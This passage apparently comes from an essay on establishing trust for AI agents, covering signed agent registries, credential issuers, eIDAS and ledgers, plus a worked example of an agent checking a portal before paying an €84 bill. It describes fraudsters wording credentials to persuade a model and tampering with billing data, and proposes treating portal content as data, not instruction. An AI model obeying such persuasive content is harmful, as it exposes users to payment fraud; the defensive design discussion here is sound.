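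*Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes an index of agents with signed descriptions and lets each client choose which credential issuers to accept. A client could also require two independent audits or check an issuer's reputation score. Somebody still has to decide which issuers are reliable, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest that others could adapt the EU's eIDAS regulation to agents. Under eIDAS, governments already monitor trusted issuers of credentials for people and companies and publish lists of them.

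*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* proposes keeping credentials and reputation records in a ledger that no single organisation controls. This could reduce dependence on one operator, but the survey acknowledges that a ledger can't verify whether the information an agent retrieves is true.

As with scores for an agent's intentions, the model's judgement should only add restrictions. The model may decline to continue when a portal's page looks odd or a tool requests too much, but it shouldn't be able to add a server to the approved list. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues would go further and let models interpret credentials written in free text, so organisations wouldn't have to agree on a common format. But a fraudster could then try to word a credential to persuade the model, so a person should confirm any access that depends on the model's interpretation.

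For the €84 bill, the user could save the portal's domain name from the supply contract, and the host could let the agent read bills there but do nothing else on the site. The host would still label everything the portal returns by its source and treat none of it as an instruction. If the account number in the portal differs from the one in the email, the agent should stop and show the user both. If they match, the payment is probably sound, because the fraudster would have to alter both. An intruder in the company's billing system could alter both, and the portal's certificate would still be valid. To catch this, the agent would need a source outside the company, such as the receiving bank's record of who holds the account.
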